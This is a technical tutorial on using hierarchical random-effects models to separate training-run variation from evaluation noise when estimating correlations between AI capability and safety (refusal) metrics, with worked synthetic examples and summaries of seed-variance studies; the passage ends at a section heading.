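# Modelling correlated safety and capability metrics across training runs with replicate evaluations

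## Training runs, repeated evaluations and the question of correlation

Training an AI model twice with the same data, code and settings produces two different models, because the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start from random values, the training examples are shuffled, and the hardware adds a little randomness. Test results also vary for a single model, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random and can handle the same question well one time and badly the next. Hierarchical models, also known as random-effects, mixed or multilevel models, are the standard statistical tool for data like these, where each of several objects has several measurements. They include a separate term for each source of randomness.

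Suppose a developer trains a model eight times in this way and scores each resulting model on capability and safety. The developer wants to know whether the more capable models tend to be less safe and, if so, how much safety they would give up by releasing the one that scores highest on capability. The answer depends on the correlation between each model's average capability and its average safety over all the evaluations that could ever be run on it. The developer can't observe these averages and has only noisy scores.

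### What the metrics count

A capability metric is usually a success rate, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or tasks it completes. Many safety metrics count refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe refusal benchmarks as sets of harmful questions that a model can answer safely only by declining. They ran one such benchmark, SORRY-Bench, with 440 unsafe requests, and recorded the percentage that a model fulfilled. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives a refusal rate, where higher is safer.

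A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. A model that refuses more requests of both kinds scores better on the first metric and worse on the second, so the correlation between safety and capability can change sign depending on the metric. The metrics also differ in how much they vary between training runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two random seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests never differed between seeds by more than 2.3 percentage points, while over-refusal on one test differed by up to 8 points.

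### From recipe to replicate

A recipe is the data, code and settings from which a developer trains a model, without the random seed (the number that fixes the shuffling and any random starting values). A training run is one execution of a recipe, and it ends in one set of weights. Language models go through two stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches that base model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Each stage has its own seed, so the runs nest:

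```
recipe
├── pretraining run 1
│   ├── post-training run 1a
│   │   ├── replicate 1: capability score, safety score
│   │   └── replicate 2: capability score, safety score
│   └── post-training run 1b
│       └── ...
└── pretraining run 2
    └── ...
```

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from 25 pretraining recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe, and gave each the same safety post-training under two seeds, producing 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Differences between recipes accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed to refuse. The rest was within recipes, with more of it between pretraining runs than between post-training seeds,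 though the intervals around all these shares are wide. Models trained with the same recipe can still have noticeably different refusal rates.

Evaluations are at the bottom of the tree. An item is one prompt, question or task, and a score averages over many items. A replicate evaluation repeats the whole evaluation on the same weights, and its result also varies. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench five times on the same model and found enough spread that a researcher's interpretation could depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between repeated samples at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. Some evaluations do give identical answers when rerun. Li and Ni (2026) face that case in *Measured or Real?* and use differently worded prompts as replicates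 instead.

Most published comparisons mix variation between training runs with variation between evaluations. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests depending on the fine-tuning seed. Sampling was also random, so the nine-point difference includes both kinds of variation, which cannot be separated using the range alone. The same problem applies to a simulated driving task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), where catastrophe rates ranged from 8% to 50% across the seeds of one configuration at the easiest level.

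Repeated testing can separate differences between training runs from evaluation noise. Whether runs differ can depend on the training method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) covers several methods for training a robot arm, including ACT and SmolVLA. The four ACT seeds at a given amount of training data differed no more than expected by chance, but the SmolVLA seeds did differ, mostly in whether the arm started moving at all.

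### Variance, covariance and correlation

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, which brings it back to the units of the score. Covariance takes two metrics at once. For each case, multiply the distance of the first metric from its mean by the distance of the second from its own mean, and average the products. (With a sample of n cases, both averages divide by n − 1, as in the formulas that Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, sets out.) The covariance is positive if the metrics tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Its size depends on the units, so the usual summary is the correlation:

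correlation = covariance ÷ (standard deviation of the first metric × standard deviation of the second)

This always lies between −1 and 1.

A correlation across only a few training runs can be weak evidence, even when it is close to 1 or −1. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Neither is a safety metric, but the same calculation would apply to one. The correlation between the two metrics is −0.99, but it comes almost entirely from the second run, which did badly on both. With three pairs, a correlation must exceed 0.997 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7,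 so three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the spread of even one metric.

### The model and its notation

Let i number the training runs, j the replicate evaluations of a run, and m the metric, with m = 1 for capability and m = 2 for safety. Then

yᵢⱼₘ = μₘ + uᵢₘ + eᵢⱼₘ

where yᵢⱼₘ is the measured score. The first term, μₘ, is the recipe's average on that metric. The run effect uᵢₘ is how far run i's own long-run average lies from the recipe's average, and the replicate noise eᵢⱼₘ is how far one replicate lies from that run's long-run average. Write τₘ for the standard deviation of the run effects and σₘ for that of the noise.

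The run effect is a random effect. The analyst treats the eight values as draws from the population of runs the recipe could have produced and estimates the spread of that population. A fixed-effects analysis would instead treat the values as eight separate constants. The random-effects treatment makes sense only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change what the analyst believes about the data. Exchangeability lets the analyst generalize from a handful of runs to those the developer never trained. The replicates within a run must also be exchangeable.

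The equation has no term for items because each score already averages over them. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, includes them. He trained 60 small agents to find an object in a grid world, re-evaluated each three times, and modelled every outcome as a mean plus a seed effect, a map effect, a seed-by-map effect and noise, with maps as the items. The AI developer Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly splits a model's score on a single question into the average it would get over endless repeats and a random component. Asking the question again shrinks only the random component.

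With two metrics, the model contains two correlations. The run-level correlation, ρᵤ, links the run effects and is the one the developer's question is about. It describes whether runs that are better on capability tend to be worse on safety. The noise correlation, ρₑ, links the replicate noise. It describes whether an evaluation that overstates a given model's capability by chance also tends to overstate its safety, which can happen if both metrics come from the same set of responses. The two correlations can differ in size and even in sign. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, show how far apart such numbers can be, using invented data on ten people measured five times each. Within a person, the two measures correlate at 0.96, but across people, after averaging each person's five measurements, they correlate at 0.13.

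### A synthetic example

The following numbers are synthetic. A developer post-trains one base model eight times with the same recipe, changing only the post-training seed, and runs each evaluation four times on each resulting model. The recipe here includes the base model, so the spread between runs excludes any variation that repeating pretraining would add.

| | Capability (task success) | Safety (refusal rate) |
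|---|---|---|
| Recipe average, μ | 60% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of run effects, τ | 2 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation of replicate noise, σ | 2 points | 6 points |

The run-level correlation is −0.6, which makes the covariance of the run effects −0.6 × 2 × 4 = −4.8. The two averages only make the scores concrete and don't affect the correlation.

If the run effects follow a normal distribution, a run 2 points above average on capability is expected to be 2.4 points below average on safety. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who knew the true run effects and released the most capable of eight models would therefore gain about 2.8 points of task success and lose about 3.4 points of refusal rate.

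A single score cannot separate a run's effect from noise. For example, a run with a safety effect of −3 has a long-run refusal rate of 77%, below the average of 80%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6, a replicate with noise of +7 is not unusual. That replicate would score 84%, making the run look safer than average when it is actually less safe.

### Thirty-two rows, eight runs

Eight runs with four replicates each give 32 rows of data, each with a capability score and a safety score. Computing the correlation between the two scores with n = 32 would be a mistake known as pseudoreplication, which is common in other fields. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains that if two blood samples are taken from every rat, the sample size is still the number of rats. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal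 experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46%, and only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

The four rows of one run are not independent, because they share a run effect. If the run came out 5 points less safe than average, that shortfall affects all four rows and would affect a fifth. The variance of the average safety score is 16/8 from the run effects plus 36/32 from the noise, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. A naive analysis that treats the 32 rows as independent gives about 1.3. With 400 replicates per model, the true standard error falls only to 1.4, because there are still only 8 runs, while the naive figure drops to 0.13. Anthropic found the same kind of gap with groups of related questions, where standard errors that allow for the grouping can be more than three times the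 naive ones.

Treating the 32 rows as independent lowers the threshold for a significant correlation. At the 5% level, a sample correlation has to reach about 0.71 in size with 8 independent pairs, but only about 0.35 with 32. If the run-level and noise correlations in the example were both zero, the 32-row test would still give a significant result roughly one time in ten, instead of the intended one in twenty. Extra replicates make this error worse, because they make the analyst more certain of a correlation that arose by chance among only eight runs. With 400 replicates per run, the test would give a significant result about four times in five.

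Treating replicates as extra cases also distorts the correlation estimate itself. In an example by Saccenti, the correlation between single measurements is 0.91, but it falls to 0.76 when the replicates are added this way.

Replicates are still useful. Averaging four of them halves the noise around each run's score, from 6 points to 3 for safety and from 2 to 1 for capability, and without repeats there would be no way to measure the noise. But replicates only add information about an existing run, so increasing the number of runs requires training again. Reveron-Fonseca followed this principle in his main comparisons, counting each training seed as one case regardless of how many maps and re-evaluations it had.

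A quick fix is to average each run's replicates and correlate the eight pairs of averages. This gives the right number of independent observations, but the averages still contain noise, so their observed correlation mixes ρᵤ with ρₑ. A hierarchical model keeps all 32 rows and records which run each belongs to. Government evaluators have begun to recommend models of this kind for AI benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software package fits them to nested evaluation data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses them to divide the variance of benchmark scores among its sources.

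## Splitting the variation in one metric into its sources

With only one metric, the model from the previous section becomes

yᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

A metric's variance components are the variance of its run effects, τ², and the variance of its replicate noise, σ². The noise is independent of the run effects, so a single score has variance τ² + σ². In the running example, this is 4 + 4 = 8 for capability and 16 + 36 = 52 for safety. A developer who evaluates each model only once can estimate the total variance of 52 for safety, but not how much of it comes from training.

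Replicates make the split possible because they are nested within runs. Each replicate belongs to one run, and the second replicate of run 5 shares only its number with the second replicate of run 6. Any difference between two replicates of the same run is therefore noise. If the second replicate of every run used the same rewording of the prompts, replicates would instead be crossed with runs, and the model would need a term for the wording.

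### Estimating the components from mean squares

For N runs with R replicates each, the mean square within runs (MSW) is the sum of the squared differences between each score and its run's average, divided by N(R − 1). Only noise varies within a run, so the expected value of MSW is the noise variance, σ².

The mean square between runs, MSB, is R times the variance of the N run averages. Each average contains the whole run effect, plus noise whose variance averaging has cut to σ²/R. The averages therefore have variance τ² + σ²/R, and multiplying by R gives MSB an expected value of Rτ² + σ². Setting both mean squares equal to their expected values and solving gives the estimates:

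- noise variance: σ̂² = MSW
- run variance: τ̂² = (MSB − MSW) ÷ R

For safety in the running example, MSW is 36 on average and MSB is 36 + 4 × 16 = 100, so the formula gives the correct run variance of (100 − 36) ÷ 4 = 16. For capability, the mean squares are 4 and 20, which gives a run variance of 4. The eight average safety scores have an expected variance of 25, so a developer who used that as the run variance, without the subtraction, would overstate it by more than half. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes this approach (the method of moments) as the least computationally demanding and crudest way to estimate variance components. The alternatives fit a full probability model to the data.

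The estimated run variance is negative whenever the run averages are closer together than noise alone would usually make them. Since a variance can't be negative, analysts normally report zero. A reported zero means that the analysis found no sign of differences between runs, but there may still be some. Li and Ni give the exact probability of a negative estimate when the scores are normally distributed. By their formula, eight runs with four replicates each would produce a negative estimate for safety about 8% of the time, even though the true variance is 16. For capability, the figure is about 2%. If the runs did not differ at all, it would be about 54%.

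### Reliability, intraclass correlation and Spearman–Brown

Reliability is the share of the variance between runs' measured scores that is due to run effects. For the average of R replicates it is

reliability = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/R)

With R = 1, this is also the correlation between two replicates of the same run, taken across runs, because the run effect is all that the two scores share. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, converts the reliability of one replicate, r₁, into the reliability of an average of R:

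reliability of R replicates = R × r₁ ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × r₁)

| Replicates per run | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With four replicates, the running example has reliabilities of 0.80 for capability and 0.64 for safety. Safety has larger run effects than capability, but its reliability is lower because its noise is larger relative to those effects. Safety would need nine replicates to reach 0.80.

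These are the true values, which a real developer would have to estimate as 1 − MSW ÷ MSB. With eight runs, the estimate is very rough. Under the same normal model, the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.95 for an estimated reliability of 0.80, and from just below zero to 0.92 for an estimate of 0.64.

Reliability also depends on what the analyst compares. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning that has to change when new facts arrive, reports an ICC of 0.949 over 20 random seeds. That figure comes from comparing eight models in two configurations each, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.1, and the differences between such models are much larger than the noise. If the running example compared unrelated models whose refusal rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, a single evaluation with the same noise would have a reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.31 between runs of one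 recipe. A published ICC for a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether the benchmark can distinguish two runs of one recipe.

High reliability does not make a metric valid. A grader that always gives longer answers higher scores makes the same error in every replicate, so its bias does not show up as noise. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about language models used as judges, whose scores can agree because the models share a bias.

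### When every run answers the same items

Items are usually crossed with runs, since every model gets the same questions. Let k number the items. The crossed model for a single answer is

yᵢₖⱼ = μ + uᵢ + bₖ + cᵢₖ + eᵢₖⱼ

The item effect bₖ is how much easier or harder item k is than the average item, across all runs. The run-by-item effect cᵢₖ is how much better or worse run i does on item k than the run's overall level and the item's difficulty would predict. For example, two runs might both refuse 80% of harmful requests, but one fails mostly on requests about fraud and the other on requests about weapons.

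When Q items make up the benchmark, the variance between the runs' scores is

V = V(run) + V(run × item) ÷ Q + V(noise) ÷ (Q × R)

Item effects drop out because all runs answer the same items. V(noise) is the noise variance of a single answer, so σ² in the running example corresponds to V(noise) ÷ Q. The example's τ² corresponds to the sum of the first two terms, because a run's long-run average on a fixed benchmark includes its luck with those particular items.

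The estimates again come from subtracting mean squares, with one mean square for each term:

- V(noise) = MS(noise)
- V(run × item) = [MS(run × item) − MS(noise)] ÷ R
- V(run) = [MS(run) − MS(run × item)] ÷ (Q × R)
- V(item) = [MS(item) − MS(run × item)] ÷ (N × R)

With only one replicate, MS(noise) can't be computed, so the second line can't be either. If a run answers a hard question correctly, we can't tell whether it learned something the other runs did not or guessed.

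This approach is part of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests. The analyst first estimates the variance components from a pilot (a G-study), then uses them to choose how many runs, items and replicates the main experiment needs (a D-study). The analyst must also state what the score should generalize to. If the claim concerns only these Q items, run-by-item effects are real differences between the models. If it concerns all the items the developer might have written, those effects are a source of error that only more items will reduce.

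### Sixty agents in a grid world

Reveron-Fonseca's October 2026 study of 60 agents in the XLand-MiniGrid simulator is an unusually complete example with trained networks. He trained 30 LSTMs, which have a memory, and 30 MLPs, which respond only to the current observation, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each agent was tested on 64 maps and had 32 steps on each to pick up a red ball. The agents' moves are partly random, so re-evaluating the same weights on the same map can give a different result. The LSTMs succeeded 84.0% of the time and the MLPs 58.9%. The LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other.

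The components for the MLP's success rate show how averaging changes which source matters:

| Source | Variance of one episode | Contribution to the variance between runs' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.00320 |
| Map | 0.0911 | none (all runs share the maps) |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.00029 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.00205 |

The training seed accounts for just over 1% of the variance in a single episode. Averaging over 64 maps divides the noise variance by 64 but leaves the seed variance unchanged, so the seed becomes the largest source of variance between scores. Evaluation noise makes up 37% of that variance for the MLP and 16% for the LSTM. The correlation between two evaluations of the same weights provides an independent check on these shares. It should equal one minus the noise share, which is 0.63 for the MLP and 0.84 for the LSTM, and the observed correlations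 were 0.70 and 0.81.

Other summaries of the same runs are much noisier. For the MLPs, noise made up 75% of the variation in the area under the learning curve (AUC), which rewards learning early as well as learning well. The MLPs all learned at nearly the same pace, so there was little real variation. Reveron-Fonseca also applied a yes/no rule that counts the task as "acquired" once an agent's success rate is at least 75% at two checkpoints in a row. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTMs and none of the MLPs acquired the task. But 76% of the variation in this result was noise. Replaying the saved checkpoints with new random moves changed the result for 8 of the 30 LSTMs, and the interval for the real seed variance included zero.

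Thresholds do this because many runs lie close to them, where a little noise can change the verdict. If the developer in the running example called a model safe when one evaluation showed a refusal rate of at least 80%, two evaluations of the same weights would lead to opposite verdicts about 40% of the time. Averaging four replicates before applying the threshold reduces this to about 28%.

In the second half of the study, Reveron-Fonseca trained more agents and found that an MLP of the LSTM's size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when the MLP could see how many steps had passed. The LSTM's lead was real and repeatable, but most of it came from keeping track of time, which a reliable measurement of the lead could not show by itself.

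### From components to the number of seeds

The same components tell a developer how many seeds a comparison of averages needs. Suppose the true gap is δ and each seed gives one paired difference with variance V. To detect the gap with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of seeds is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

Reveron-Fonseca applied this to the gap between LSTM and MLP. The table gives the number of seeds needed with one evaluation per run and then with three.

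| Metric | Noise share of the gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 25% | 43 / 36 | 11 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
| Area under the learning curve | 19% | 9 / 8 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Task acquired (yes/no) | 76% | 369 / 183 | 93 / 46 | 24 / 12 |

Extra evaluations halve the number of training runs needed for the yes/no verdict but reduce it little for final success, where most of the variance comes from real differences between runs and only more runs will average it out. The learning-curve metric seems to need the fewest runs, but the gap to be detected is also smaller, at 5.8 points compared with 25.1 for final success.

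All these figures assume that the 64 test maps are the only ones of interest. For a claim about new maps, the formula must also include the map term, and estimating the gap to within 5 points would take 178 seeds instead of 21. No number of seeds would be enough to estimate the MLP's own success rate that precisely, because the choice of 64 maps alone leaves an uncertainty of more than 7 points either way. The agents were tiny, with at most 11,367 parameters in this part of the study, and the figures apply to one task. The method can be applied to larger models, but the components have to be estimated again.

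In the running example, suppose the developer wants to know whether a second recipe changes the refusal rate by 5 points. The runs of the two recipes are not paired, so both averages are uncertain and the number of runs given by the formula doubles. With four replicates per run, V is 16 + 9 = 25, and the developer needs 16 runs of each recipe. With one replicate per run, the developer would need 33. Unlimited replicates would lower the number only to 11.

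Few language-model studies can include that many training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect the largest effect in their Greek fine-tunes and about 40 to detect one half that size, both more than they could run.

A pilot may also give the wrong V for the comparison that ends up mattering. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models 761 times to test whether the order and arrangement of training data affect mathematical skill. Their largest effect of order was 0.062, above the expected detection limit of 0.054 with three seeds, but two repeats of the comparison gave +0.010 and −0.015. Part of the problem was selection, since the largest of several noisy differences is usually an overestimate. The noise also varied between comparisons, with a detection limit of 0.031 for a pair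 of orders chosen in advance and 0.144 for the pair that the search picked out.

### Fine-tuning seeds and harmful answers

In a comparable experiment on safety, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, then scored every checkpoint on SORRY-Bench at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful in every combination, regardless of seed. Smaller effects did depend on the seed. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed could have concluded otherwise.

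Their five repeat evaluations covered only the base model and one fine-tuned version, and they reported the lowest and highest scores instead of variances, so the variance components can't be calculated. But the number of prompts limits the replicate noise. With 440 independent prompts and a fulfilment rate near 78%, its standard deviation can't exceed about 2 points. Five evaluations of identical models would then span at most about 4.6 points on average, half of the 9 points between the luckiest and unluckiest Llama seeds. That 9-point gap is the largest from 20 sets of five models, so selection explains some of the excess. Still, real differences between the seeds are the more likely explanation, because models answer many prompts the same way every time, which probably keeps the noise well below the limit.

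### Seed noise and item-sampling error

Most papers that report an error bar for a benchmark score calculate it from the variation across items, to estimate how much the score would change if the benchmark had contained other questions. This interval covers V(item), V(run × item) and V(noise), each divided by Q. It leaves out V(run) because it is based on a single run. The spread across seeds on one benchmark includes V(run) but not V(item).

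Studies from 2026 that report both item-sampling error and variation across seeds differ on which is larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the item-sampling error of their 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points, while scores from three seeds spanned 7.7 points. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which covers sentence models for Latin, finds the two about equal, also with three seeds. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) used seeds only to restart the evaluation of one fixed model with almost no randomness in its answers. It reports standard deviations below half a point across those seeds and calls item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty, but its standard deviations don't measure variation between training runs.

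Training can add far more variation than either. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained with the same recipe but different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. Repeated evaluations of the first model alone would have given a narrow error bar that excluded the other two scores. By contrast, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports variation of 0.3 points over three training runs, while re-evaluating fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points. When runs differ no more than repeated evaluations of one model do, the estimated run variance is close to zero.

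*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how an item-based interval can mislead. At one seed, enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate by 1 percentage point (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0). The improvement disappeared with new seeds, but chance could also explain this, since the interval barely excluded zero.

### Lucky seeds and new test items

Differences between runs on a fixed benchmark can be real for that benchmark and still predict almost nothing about performance on other items. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did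 best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

The runs differed in which images they got wrong. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, we would expect 22.0% of runs to get both right, and 21.8% did. Each run behaved almost as if it tossed a separate weighted coin for each image. In the crossed model, this pattern corresponds to a large run-by-item variance and hardly any run variance.

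To estimate the run variance, Jordan subtracted the part that independent errors would produce:

run variance ≈ variance of test-set error − (sum of each image's own variance) ÷ n²

Here n is the number of test images, and an image's variance is the share of runs that get it right times the share that get it wrong. (The exact formula multiplies the result by n ÷ (n − 1).) The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 points on the test set and 0.033 points for new images of the same kind. Rerunning a classifier's evaluation gives the same answers, so the scores have a reliability of 1 for a claim about these 10,000 images. Their reliability for a claim about new images is (0.033 ÷ 0.149)², or about 0.05. A developer who picked the best of many runs on the test set would therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images.

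Jordan found exceptions. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, nearly all the spread would carry over to new test items, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points out of 0.56. The same was true of the language model BERT-large, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Its spread on a paraphrase test was 2.24 points, of which 2.08 would carry over, whereas 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT-base had a spread of 0.80 points, of which only 0.21 would. The run variance also rose, for reasons Jordan does not explain, when the test items differed in kind from the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, three such test sets had at least six times as much run variance as the ordinary one.

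### Do runs of a language model really differ?

The closest equivalent for pretraining is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 small language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy but, as with the image classifiers, got different questions right. The answers from two seeds had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

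Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and in both the training error jumped suddenly partway through. The low scores in the Greek fine-tunes and in *Projected Distillation* also look more like occasional failures than ordinary scatter. If that pattern is common, a single variance describes the runs of a language model poorly, because most runs would be nearly interchangeable and a few bad ones would account for most of τ² and determine any correlation between metrics.

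There is more reason to expect real differences between runs in safety metrics. Many safety tests use prompts designed to be unlike anything in post-training. Jordan found extra run variance in a similar case, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work. The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, covered in a later section, did find differences between models from one recipe. In PolyPythias, however, measures of gender bias varied a lot between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this came from small or poor-quality tests rather than real differences in bias.

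This matters for the correlation between capability and safety because a correlation needs variation in both metrics. If the run effects on either metric have a standard deviation of zero, their covariance is also zero, and the correlation is zero divided by zero. There is also no trade-off to make when choosing which run to release. If capability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, as it did for the image classifiers, releasing the most capable of eight runs would gain only about 0.04 points over the average run, so the developer might as well choose the safest.

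It therefore makes sense to check each metric for run variance before estimating a correlation. With eight runs and four replicates of each, the difference between runs is significant at the 5% level under the usual test when MSB is more than about 2.4 times MSW. In the running example, where the runs differ on both metrics, the test would detect this 84% of the time for capability but only 54% for safety. A significant result shows only that the runs differ on this particular benchmark. To check whether the differences extend to new items, the developer can repeat Jordan's experiment by splitting the items in half and seeing whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other.

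## A joint model of a safety and a capability metric

Separate analyses of capability and safety show how much the runs differ on each metric, but not whether the runs that are high on one are low on the other. A joint model estimates this relationship from the same 32 rows of scores. It allows a correlation between each run's capability and safety effects (ρᵤ), and between each replicate's two noise terms (ρₑ).

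### Two covariance matrices

A covariance matrix is a square table with variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere. The run effects have one such matrix, T, and the replicate noise has another, S:

```
T = | τ₁²        ρᵤτ₁τ₂ |        S = | σ₁²        ρₑσ₁σ₂ |
    | ρᵤτ₁τ₂     τ₂²    |            | ρₑσ₁σ₂     σ₂²    |
```

In the running example, T has variances of 4 and 16 and a covariance of −4.8. S has variances of 4 and 36. We'll use two values for its covariance, 0 for independent noise and 0.3 × 2 × 6 = 3.6 for a noise correlation of +0.3.

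The model assumes that the noise is independent of the run effects, that runs are independent of each other, and that the noise is independent across replicates. Only the two terms within a pair can be related. The covariance formulas need no other assumptions, though significance tests usually also assume normal distributions.

### From run effects to the observed correlation

Suppose the developer averages R replicates of each run. Each average is the recipe's mean plus the run effect plus the average noise. To find the covariance between the two averages, multiply (run effect + average noise) for capability by the same sum for safety. This gives four products:

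- Run effect × run effect has an expected value of ρᵤτ₁τ₂.
- The two products of a run effect and noise have an expected value of zero, because noise is independent of the run effects.
- Average noise × average noise expands into R² products of single noise terms, divided by R². Only the R products that come from the same replicate have a nonzero expected value, ρₑσ₁σ₂, so the total is ρₑσ₁σ₂ ÷ R.

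The covariance matrix of the run averages is therefore T + S/R, and the observed correlation is

observed correlation = (ρᵤτ₁τ₂ + ρₑσ₁σ₂/R) ÷ √[(τ₁² + σ₁²/R) × (τ₂² + σ₂²/R)]

With four replicates and a noise correlation of +0.3, this is (−4.8 + 0.9) ÷ √(5 × 25), or −0.35. The true run-level correlation is −0.6 throughout this table:

| Replicates per run | Independent noise | Noise correlation +0.3 |
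|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| 4 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 16 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

Noise affects the result in two ways, which are easier to see when the formula uses reliabilities:

observed correlation = ρᵤ × √(rel₁ × rel₂) + ρₑ × √[(1 − rel₁) × (1 − rel₂)]

Noise in the scores shrinks the observed correlation between the two metrics towards zero, even if the noise is independent between them. Correlated noise also adds its own contribution, which can have the opposite sign to the run-level correlation. With one replicate per run, a noise correlation of +0.4 would cancel the run-level correlation of −0.6, and a higher one would make the more capable runs look safer.

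If the runs don't differ, T is zero and R cancels out of the formula. The observed correlation then equals the noise correlation, no matter how many replicates the developer averages. Some training recipes may come close to this case. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent, which differed only in the training step chosen for release and, for one run, the learning rate. Their average scores were within about 2 points of each other. Scores on individual benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because of evaluation noise. We could therefore learn little about training from a correlation between two such benchmarks across the three runs.

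### Genetic correlation and the cost of choosing a run

Quantitative geneticists have long used the same decomposition. They split the correlation between two traits in a population into a genetic correlation and an environmental one:

phenotypic correlation = r(genetic) × h₁h₂ + r(environmental) × √[(1 − h₁²) × (1 − h₂²)]

Here h² is a trait's heritability, the share of its variance that comes from genes. Heritability corresponds to reliability, and the environment corresponds to replicate noise. Good feed could make a cow both more fertile and able to produce more milk, even if the genes that raise milk yield reduce fertility. A breeder who selects cows for milk needs the genetic correlation, because calves inherit their mothers' genes but not the effects of the feed.

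A developer who releases the run with the highest measured capability is in a similar position, since users get the model's long-run behaviour and not the luck of its evaluation. With eight runs and normally distributed scores, the chosen run's expected long-run safety differs from the average by

1.42 × ρᵤτ₁τ₂ ÷ √(τ₁² + σ₁²/R)

With one replicate, this is 1.42 × (−4.8) ÷ √8, a loss of 2.4 points of refusal rate. The noise correlation does not appear in the formula, but it affects the safety score that the developer sees. If the noise correlation is +0.3, the chosen run's measured refusal rate is on average only 0.6 points below the mean of all eight runs, because noise that raised its capability score tended to raise its safety score too. This hides three-quarters of the real loss. With four replicates, the real loss is 3.1 points and the measured loss is 2.5. The real loss is larger than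 with one replicate because the developer is better at finding the most capable run. Evaluating the chosen run's safety again with new replicates would remove the bias in its measured refusal rate.

### When two metrics share noise

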